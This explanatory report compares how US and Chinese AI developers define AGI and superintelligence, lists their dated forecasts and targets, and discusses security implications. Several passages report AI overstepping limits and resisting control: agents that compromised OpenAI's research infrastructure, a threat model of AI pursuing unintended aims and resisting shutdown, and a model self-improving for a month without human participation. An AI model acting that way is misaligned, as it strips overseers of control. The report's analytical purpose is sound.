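# American and Chinese plans for AI that surpasses humans at all tasks by 2030, and what they mean for security

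## What it means to surpass humans at all tasks

Several of the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) say they are building systems that will outperform people at all or nearly all tasks. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba in China. Some of their leaders expect to succeed by about 2030. Such systems could do scientific research, write software, run businesses and plan military operations, so who has them and whether anyone can control them are matters of national security. The developers do not all define their goal in the same way.

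Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was superhuman at only one game, so the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) does not count it as a superintelligence.

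Transformative AI is defined by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AGI could have consequences on that scale or beyond it. But an AI that automated only chemistry might transform the world without being general, and an AGI that cost too much to run might change very little.

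### The developers' own wordings

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify which humans, and "economically valuable" makes the threshold depend on what people pay for. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define the term. When OpenAI gives a date for AGI today, readers therefore cannot assume that it is using the charter's definition.

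In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" much more specifically. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use everything a person working remotely can use, and work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, together or on separate jobs, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

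Google DeepMind's founders define AGI differently. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity. Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an earlier interview that AGI was a machine able to do the cognitive things people can typically do. Legg has since split the idea in two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole human range, up to inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies, and ASI goes beyond it. Legg also suggests a test, which a system passes if it can do every typical human task and teams of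 people with full access to it then spend months looking for a weak point without finding one.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In a speech at Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025, he described a path to ASI in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and overtakes them. He offered no test that would show when Alibaba had reached the last stage. Two Chinese commentators, Yang Yanqing and An Xu, use a stricter definition in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), reserving the name ASI for a system that consistently beats organisations of tens of thousands of top experts. Their definition is so close to the one in *From AGI to ASI*, published two months earlier,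 that they probably took it from there.

| Term | Measured against | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI charter | "Humans", unspecified | Not excluded |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Nobel Prize winners | Only through machines it controls |
| Minimal AGI, Legg | Most people | No |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person | No |
| AGI, Rendall and colleagues | The most competent people | No |
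| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working together | Robotics left aside |

The middle column covers systems of very different ability. To count as ASI for Genewein and colleagues, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and let it do the work. A newspaper report of AI "surpassing humans" could refer to a system this capable or to one about as able as an ordinary person.

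Physical work matters more for security than most of the definitions suggest, because a system that designs a better missile still needs a factory to make it. OpenAI's definition, read literally, includes bricklaying and nursing, but the others are mostly limited to work done on a computer.

All of these definitions also describe ability, and a country may have an able system for years before its ministries, factories and armed forces rely on it. One reason is that the system may at first cost too much to use widely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Another reason is that institutions take time to put ideas into use. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas have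 to get through procurement and production.

### A famous proof and a picture of coffee mugs

"Surpassing humans" could also refer to what a system can do at its best or to what it does every time. Two events in November 2026 show how wide the gap between them can be.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", Alpöge says he guided Anthropic's model Claude for much of the way and then fell behind it. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

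It was one of a series of such results. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch. Outside mathematics, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

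Four days after Alpöge's release, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best models still make mistakes on questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wanted to find easy questions that models fail, since most tests measure how hard a question they can answer. They wrote questions that a person can answer by looking or by common sense. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would strike people as absurd. They then developed each question they kept into a set of four close variants.

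Kelly and colleagues gave the finished test of 544 questions to 18 models. On a single try, the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the team gave credit for a family of question variants only if a model was right consistently, across the variants and on repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. One of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between its best and its consistent performance. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

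These numbers overstate how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues threw out the questions that their five models already handled. They may understate the trouble in practice, though. Each item is a single question, and an AI at work chains many steps together. If mistakes fell at random, a system that got 97% of its steps right would finish a 20-step job without an error only about 54% of the time. (One that checks its own work could do better.)

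A model can produce a proof and still miscount mugs because a proof checker can reject bad attempts with little computation. The model may fail a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. No such checker exists for counting mugs, or for most of what soldiers and civil servants do.

The definitions classify a system that can do the first and not quite the second differently. Amodei gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI can do, so the system meets his definition in mathematics. It would fail Legg's test for minimal AGI because people looked for weak points and found them, even though it already has some of the exceptional abilities that Legg assigns to full AGI. OpenAI's charter doesn't settle the question, because neither feat shows much about how well the system would do most paid work. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be similarly uneven, already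 superhuman at many tasks by the time it is adequate at the rest.

### Beyond the human level

They also doubt that the human level is a natural stopping place. Their reasoning starts from a formal measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the report's co-authors, proposed in 2007. In symbols, an agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle pose. V is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks carry the most weight. Nobody can compute this score, and Genewein and colleagues do not apply it literally. They use it to show that intelligence runs along a continuum and that the human level is not a special point on it. They see four routes from AGI to ASI, any of which could run in parallel: more computing power,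 new kinds of AI, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. They leave open how much shortages, costs and diminishing returns would slow each route. They add that even an ASI would face physical and mathematical limits.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending on compute grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can achieve. Together, these factors increase "effective" compute about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. Each factor is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. The chips used to train a model can then run it, which is how Amodei arrives at millions of copies.

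Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training takes vast amounts of compute, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough chips. A thief would get everything the system had learned, which is not possible with a human scientist.

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI does research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code and speeds up work on the next models. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that within a few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. Whether this loop would keep accelerating progress or lose momentum depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find.

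### Forecasts, targets and roadmaps

Commentators tend to use "plan" for three kinds of statement that developers make about the future: forecasts, internal targets and roadmaps. A forecast is what someone expects to happen. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported Altman's forecast that by 2030 there should be models able to do things people cannot. Legg's even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is also a forecast. An internal target is a goal that an organisation sets for itself and assigns people and chips to. In October 2025 Altman announced such targets for an automated AI researcher, and said that OpenAI might well miss them. A roadmap gives the order of the steps and may give no dates, as with Wu's three stages.

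Targets, forecasts and undated roadmaps are evidence of different things. Outsiders can learn something from a company's target about how it is spending its money now, even if the company later postpones the date. A forecast can come true without the forecaster doing anything, and it may also be a sales pitch. An undated roadmap shows a direction, but an intelligence analyst has no basis for inferring a deadline from it.

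### What security analysts ask

Amodei suggests imagining that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and asking what a national security adviser should worry about. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND gave a US Senate subcommittee a more developed list in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. Each of the five problems depends on a different part of the definitions.

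One security concern is a wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind. Peak performance in one field might be enough for this, without full AGI. Another is a broad shift in national power, which depends on deployment. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first, so the date of the first AGI may not be the date on which power shifts.

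AGI might also coach non-experts through making a weapon of mass destruction. This would require expert knowledge and patient teaching, which is far less than superintelligence, although Mitre notes that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it. The fourth problem is an AI that acts independently, pursuing aims its makers did not intend and, in the extreme case, resisting attempts to switch it off. This problem depends on autonomy, which both OpenAI and Amodei include in their definitions as something they want.

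The last problem is instability as states and companies race to build AGI. Mitre argues that beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology, because a government that thinks its rival is close may act on that belief even if it is wrong. A loose forecast could do real harm if someone mistakes it for a plan. Governments also cannot deal with the five problems one at a time. Mitre stressed, in remarks summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that progress on one may worsen another. For instance, a state that hurries to get the wonder weapon first gives its rivals a reason to hurry too.

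## The dates American developers have given

A stated date is a year or period that a developer or its leader has publicly given for AGI, ASI or a similar system. American companies have given more than a dozen since 2023. Most come from an interview, an essay or a livestream, and some appeared in headlines without their qualifications, so the original wording matters.

### OpenAI's forecasts

In July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, it wrote that such systems could arrive within the decade. Altman wrote in a September 2024 essay that superintelligence might come "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from that essay ends in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, so his estimate was vaguer than OpenAI's and allowed rather more time. Neither OpenAI nor Altman gave a test for recognising a superintelligence.

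At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come earlier than most people think and "matter much less", as Heath reported for The Verge. He expected the world to go on mostly as before, with faster growth, and a long period of development between AGI and superintelligence. He thought many of the safety worries belonged to that later period. So, at least as Altman uses the terms, an OpenAI date for AGI is not a date for machines surpassing people in general.

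A month later Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to Fortune (2025), rumours followed that OpenAI already had AGI, and Altman tried to lower his admirers' expectations. Futurism pointed out that the word "traditionally" is vague. OpenAI's formal definition concerns economically valuable work, but Altman has also called AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky". Time treated generality as the key feature of AGI, which it said could both run a complex coding project from start to finish and write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

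The same blog post also made a more modest forecast that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that systems that can work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He also wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, but gave no year.

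Altman's best-known date, 2030, comes from a September 2025 interview with the German newspaper Die Welt. He said he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by then. Fortune ran Quiroz-Gutierrez's article under the much broader headline that Altman thinks AI "will surpass human intelligence by 2030". It republished a version of the article in June 2026, which made the nine-month-old forecast look new.

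Doing some things that people cannot do is a far lower standard than surpassing them generally, and chess programs already meet it. Altman also told Die Welt that in another couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, and that he would then begin to think the word superintelligence fitted. He said he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy in the "not very distant future", which would leave more than half to people.

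In 2026 Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant this as a "spiritual statement" and that AGI would still take a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go is settled, because they are "going to go to AGI", but he did not say in what year.

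In interviews for Time in August 2026, Altman spoke of OpenAI having an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). This is the nearest date any of the companies has given for AGI under that name. It is hard to use because the system need not be on sale and Altman himself decides whether to call it AGI, so outsiders could learn that he had done so and still not know what the system can do.

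Altman had made much the same complaint about the term. Asked during a livestream in October 2025 when AGI would happen, he replied that the word had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting some years. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and define what that meant, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

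### The research intern and the automated researcher

The automated researcher was the second of two internal targets OpenAI made public that day. The first was an automated research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Altman presented both dates as plausible but not certain in livestream remarks quoted in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026).

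OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the later system as one "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". He also thought it possible that deep learning systems, the kind behind all of today's leading models, were "less than a decade away from superintelligence". Both remarks appear in Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, a digest of a TechCrunch report. A decade from his remark ends in late 2035, so his estimate allows for superintelligence in 2030 but does not predict it that early.

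OpenAI met the intern target. By July 2026, Noam Brown, one of its senior researchers, had told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI announced that it had met the target on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defines an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take an experienced person a few days.

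The system that OpenAI announced works "under human direction", which is less autonomy than some readers had expected. Earlier in 2026 Pachocki gave an interview for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), and a summary of that article describes the intern as able to tackle a few days' work independently. The stronger wording may be the journalist's or the summariser's, so it does not show that OpenAI lowered its goal.

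Most of the evidence OpenAI published is about how much its staff use agents. At the start of the year, the typical researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Until June, people in the research organisation worked more hours in total than their agents ran. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

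According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, that last figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, so it shouldn't be read as three artificial researchers for every human one. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI itself cautions that overall AI progress probably won't keep up with such figures, because its researchers will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and because experiments need compute no matter how quickly they are written.

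The success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier review tasks that researchers had given to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Cases with uncertain outcomes were excluded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The "few days" in OpenAI's definition is several times longer than that, and the company found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

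In the same data, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research identified by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category of work grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Unlike the intern, an automated researcher would have to take over some of these decisions. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI was more guarded in September, saying the researcher would "work under human supervision".

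OpenAI has kept its original target of March 2028 for the researcher, despite interruptions to training over the summer. On July 20, it temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In September, the company wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. By its own account, the target depends on safety, because it said it would slow or stop if it could not safeguard a system sufficiently.

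Even if an automated researcher arrives on schedule, it would not surpass people at everything. Pachocki told Heaven that he does not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, and argued that they could transform the world without reaching that level. A system that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at most other jobs would meet the target. It could also matter much more for security than a system with the opposite strengths, because of what it might build next.

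### Anthropic

Anthropic's dates are easier to follow over time because they all concern the "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei first described it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. In a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, he gave the range that people now quote, possibly 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. A month later, in recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, puts powerful AI perhaps one to two years away, but again possibly much further off.

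Journalists have tended to repeat the year and omit the qualifications. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei believes AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027. The January 2025 Ars Technica report he links to uses "could" instead of "will", and its headline gives the date as "shortly after 2027".

The most recent date comes from Anthropic as a company, not from Amodei personally. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14, outlines two possible states of the competition between the United States and China in 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". This forecast sets only a latest date, so a system that arrived in early 2027 would fit it, as would one that arrived during 2028. The date is about a year later than the one Anthropic gave the White House. The wording is also firmer than Amodei's usually is, because the paper uses "expect" instead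 of "could" and omits the warning that it might take much longer. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, and a near and definite date helps that argument.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, but Anthropic uses "transformative" for a level of intelligence, which it identifies with the country of geniuses. By Anthropic's definition, transformative AI could exist in 2028 before it had much effect on the world. The company does expect large effects soon. It argues, for example, that a government could deploy a model's new military capability in weeks. But it also treats adoption as a separate front of the competition, on which a country with slightly weaker models could make up ground. The 2028 date applies to the models, and Anthropic gave no date for their spread through the economy.

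### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has long been the more cautious of the Google DeepMind founders, partly because his definition of AGI is more demanding. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AGI was five to ten years away. In June 2026 he put it at around 2030, plus or minus a year. By October, according to the Free Press Journal, he expected it within two to three years and said that he was "updating nearer and nearer". That means late 2028 to late 2029, so his central estimate had moved about a year earlier in four months. His definition does not seem to have changed.

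Legg, unusually, gives a probability. In 2023 he told Patel that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he later gave the same odds and year for minimal AGI. On November 25, 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, as Digg reported in "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". Legg is one of the field's most consistent optimists, and the provisional figure still leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI takes longer. His forecast is compatible with Hassabis's, which is for something close to what Legg calls full AGI and so would be expected to come later.

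### Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably decide what path the technology takes. He wants everyone to have their own superintelligence to help with their goals. The letter gives no year for superintelligence to arrive and no definition that would let a reader check whether it had. In a podcast interview that September, he explained why Meta was spending as if the date were early. If superintelligence proved possible in three years and Meta had built its data centres for five, he said, the company would be poorly placed for what he considered the most important technology in history. He thought that worse than wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars. A company can reason this way without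 believing that the early date is likely, so Meta's spending is weak evidence of when Zuckerberg expects superintelligence.

Elon Musk gives the boldest dates. His AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and is called SpaceXAI. In March 2024 he posted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be no later than 2027. He expected it to be smarter than all humans combined in 2030 or 2031. Both forecasts had slipped by one to two years in 22 months. Musk has not stated a test for "smarter". He has also made predictions without dates, such as his June 2026 remark, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future".

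Microsoft's nearest date is for office work. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. That would be between February and August 2027. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, as THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft is thus prepared to accept less autonomy in its models, while OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of its definition of success. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

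Safe Superintelligence has the most direct aim and the widest range of dates. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in 2024 with two colleagues to build a single product, safe superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He also thought that current methods would bring some further progress and then stall, and that the field needed new ideas.

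### The dates side by side

| Developer and speaker | Latest statement | What is to arrive | Stated date | Kind | How it has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Altman | Aug 2026 | Internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Forecast | No year in Jan 2025 |
| OpenAI, Altman | Sept 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | Forecast | In 2024, superintelligence in "a few thousand days" |
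| OpenAI, Pachocki | Oct 2025 | Superintelligence | Possibly before late 2035 | Forecast | OpenAI in 2023: possibly this decade |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated research intern | Sept 2026 | Target | Met |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target | Unchanged since Oct 2025 |
| Anthropic, Amodei | Jan 2026 | Powerful AI | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 | Forecast | "As early as 2026" in 2024; 2026 or 2027 in 2025 |
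| Anthropic | May 2026 | Transformative AI | By 2028 | Forecast | About a year later than in March 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AGI, full human cognitive range | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Forecast | 2029 to 2031 in June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Legg | Nov 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028, 65% likely | Forecast | Up from 50% |
| Meta, Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Personal superintelligence | No year | Direction only | – |
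| SpaceXAI, Musk | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | 2026 or 2027 | Forecast | 2025 in March 2024 |
| SpaceXAI, Musk | Jan 2026 | AI smarter than all people together | 2030 or 2031 | Forecast | 2029 in March 2024 |
| Microsoft, Suleyman | Feb 2026 | Automation of most office tasks | Feb to Aug 2027 | Forecast | – |
| Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever | Nov 2025 | AI that learns like a person, then surpasses people | 2030 to 2045 | Forecast | – |

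Only OpenAI's dates for its two research systems are targets. The others, apart from Zuckerberg's, are forecasts, and most of them fall between the end of 2026 and 2031. The speakers also largely agree that progress could be fast if AI speeds up AI research. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that progress would look very different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. Anthropic cites AI's acceleration of AI research as one reason it expects the country of geniuses soon.

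Hassabis and Legg have become more confident of an early arrival, while Musk and Anthropic have moved their dates back. The forecasts are now closer together than they were in early 2025, when Musk expected AI smarter than any human that same year and Hassabis was about to give a range of five to ten years.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions. Altman could have a system he calls AGI by the end of 2026, Legg could see minimal AGI in 2027, and Hassabis's version could arrive in 2029, without any of them being wrong. Definitions have a harder time explaining the gap between Musk and Sutskever, because both are talking about AI that surpasses people. Musk's latest year for AI smarter than any individual is three years before Sutskever's earliest. Brockman and Sutskever have a more basic disagreement about whether the present kind of model leads to AGI at all.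 If Sutskever is right, the early dates for general superiority are all wrong, because the people who gave them are mostly counting on the same methods.

None of these statements gives a date by which AI will surpass people at all tasks. The closest are Amodei's, which refers to "almost everything", and Musk's, which forecasts AI smarter than all of humanity in 2030 or 2031. Musk's forecast is about intelligence, though, and a very intelligent system may still be unable to do physical work such as fixing a roof. Hassabis and Legg forecast AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's targets cover a single profession. The statements barely mention physical work. The robots Altman described for 2027 would be able to do tasks in the real world, but he did not suggest that they would do them better than people.

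A company might also build a system that can do everything without wanting it to do everything. Altman and Pachocki took that position in a 2026 note, covered by TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. They do not control whether their customers, or other governments, would show the same restraint.

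## The goals and dates of Chinese developers

Chinese developers give dates for their plans for money, chips and electricity, but hardly ever for AGI or ASI. Alibaba and Zhipu have described in some detail what they are building, but neither has given a year for achieving it. Alibaba is the e-commerce and cloud computing company that makes the Qwen models, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. The Chinese state's well-known date of 2030 comes from a 2017 plan whose goal is not superintelligence.

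### Alibaba's path to superintelligence

Wu set out his three stages at Alibaba's Apsara conference on September 24, 2025. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has a full English transcript. Wu described AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, whose purpose is to free people from 80% of routine work. He described ASI as a system that goes beyond human cognition and can improve itself. He said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and treated it as a step toward ASI.

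In the stage Wu calls "emergence of intelligence", models learned from text on the internet until they could converse and reason through several steps. In "autonomous action", a person sets a goal and the AI breaks it into smaller tasks, uses software to do them, and writes new software when necessary. Wu thought the industry had reached this second stage in 2025.

The final stage, "self-iteration", requires AI to have raw data from the physical world, because outside writing, mathematics and code it learns mostly from summaries that people have made. Wu gave the example of a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys. An AI with all the data from the cars themselves might design a far better one. The stage also requires AI to teach itself by building its own training systems, improving its own data and redesigning its own architecture. Wu expects an early form of ASI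 to emerge from this stage, but did not say when the stage would begin or end.

The scheme was not very original. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) likened it to a Google DeepMind framework whose levels of AGI end at "superhuman". But large Chinese technology companies had mostly avoided talking about superintelligence. The newsletter writer afraw (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, thought this was the first time one of them had seriously promoted it.

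In the speech, Wu gave dates only for infrastructure. Alibaba had announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. He also expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. The company had spent 190 billion of the 380 billion yuan by the end of June 2026, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026), a report for the newspaper National Business Daily.

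Alibaba's spending is speeding up. A report in 北京商报, *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), puts its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 at about 67.7 billion yuan, 75% more than a year earlier. If nearly all of that is for AI, Alibaba will spend the rest of the 380 billion yuan in about three more quarters, most of a year early. The plan is still modest by American standards, at a little over a quarter of the couple of hundred billion dollars that Zuckerberg was prepared to waste.

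At the next Apsara conference, on September 22, 2026, Wu announced a new goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) It is unclear whether this is more ambitious than the old goal, because Wu gave no figure for 2022 in his 2025 speech. If Alibaba had about 2 gigawatts in 2022, the new goal is the same tenfold increase in different units. 叶 reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs that Alibaba has 5 to 6 gigawatts now and would add one or two a year, though reaching 20 by 2032 would require adding about 2.4 a year. Wu said that a worldwide shortage of data centre equipment was holding the company back.

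Wu spoke less about superintelligence this time and more about selling intelligence as a commodity. In Alibaba's own press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), he estimates that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people and might eventually do a thousand times as much. He gave no date for that either. *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), reports him saying that the technical path to ASI is gradually becoming clear, almost exactly what he said the year before. Alibaba is training Qwen 4 and plans later models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Wu presented these models as a further step towards ASI.

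Wu now names recursive self-improvement as the specific route to superintelligence, according to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026), an article on the technology site DoNews. Alibaba let its Qwen3.8-Max model work on itself for more than a month with no human participation. The model built its own training data, designed experiments, looked for its own faults and completed 33 rounds of improvement. Its score on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45.

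Alibaba attributes that gain to self-improvement combined with other training techniques, so it is hard to tell how much the model itself contributed. Five points from 33 rounds does not look like a runaway process, although a model that got slightly better every month without any staff would still be very valuable. The process does not seem to have used raw data from the physical world, which was Wu's other requirement.

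Some Chinese observers doubt that Alibaba can build models, chips and data centres all at once. Wang Chao, who founded the Wenyuan think tank, told Beijing Business Today that doing so makes extreme demands on a company's coordination, technical experience and commercial skill, and that the outcome is quite uncertain.

### Zhipu's two-year plan

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, sent his staff a letter titled "The great wave has arrived" on July 11, 2026. The business outlet 36Kr (36氪) published the Chinese text in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). Tang writes that since the end point is AGI, short-term profits and industry fashions are only scenery on the way. He announces a two-year plan called Touch High, under which Zhipu will put AGI research ahead of quick earnings from applications. 36Kr's headline quotes his view that failing to reach the summit is failure.

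*China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) quotes Tang's description of AGI as "the aggregation of all human intelligence". American developers mean much less by AGI. Tang's version is closer to Musk's AI that is smarter than all humans combined, and Genewein and colleagues would probably classify it as ASI. The plan lasts two years, but Tang did not predict that Zhipu would reach AGI by July 2028.

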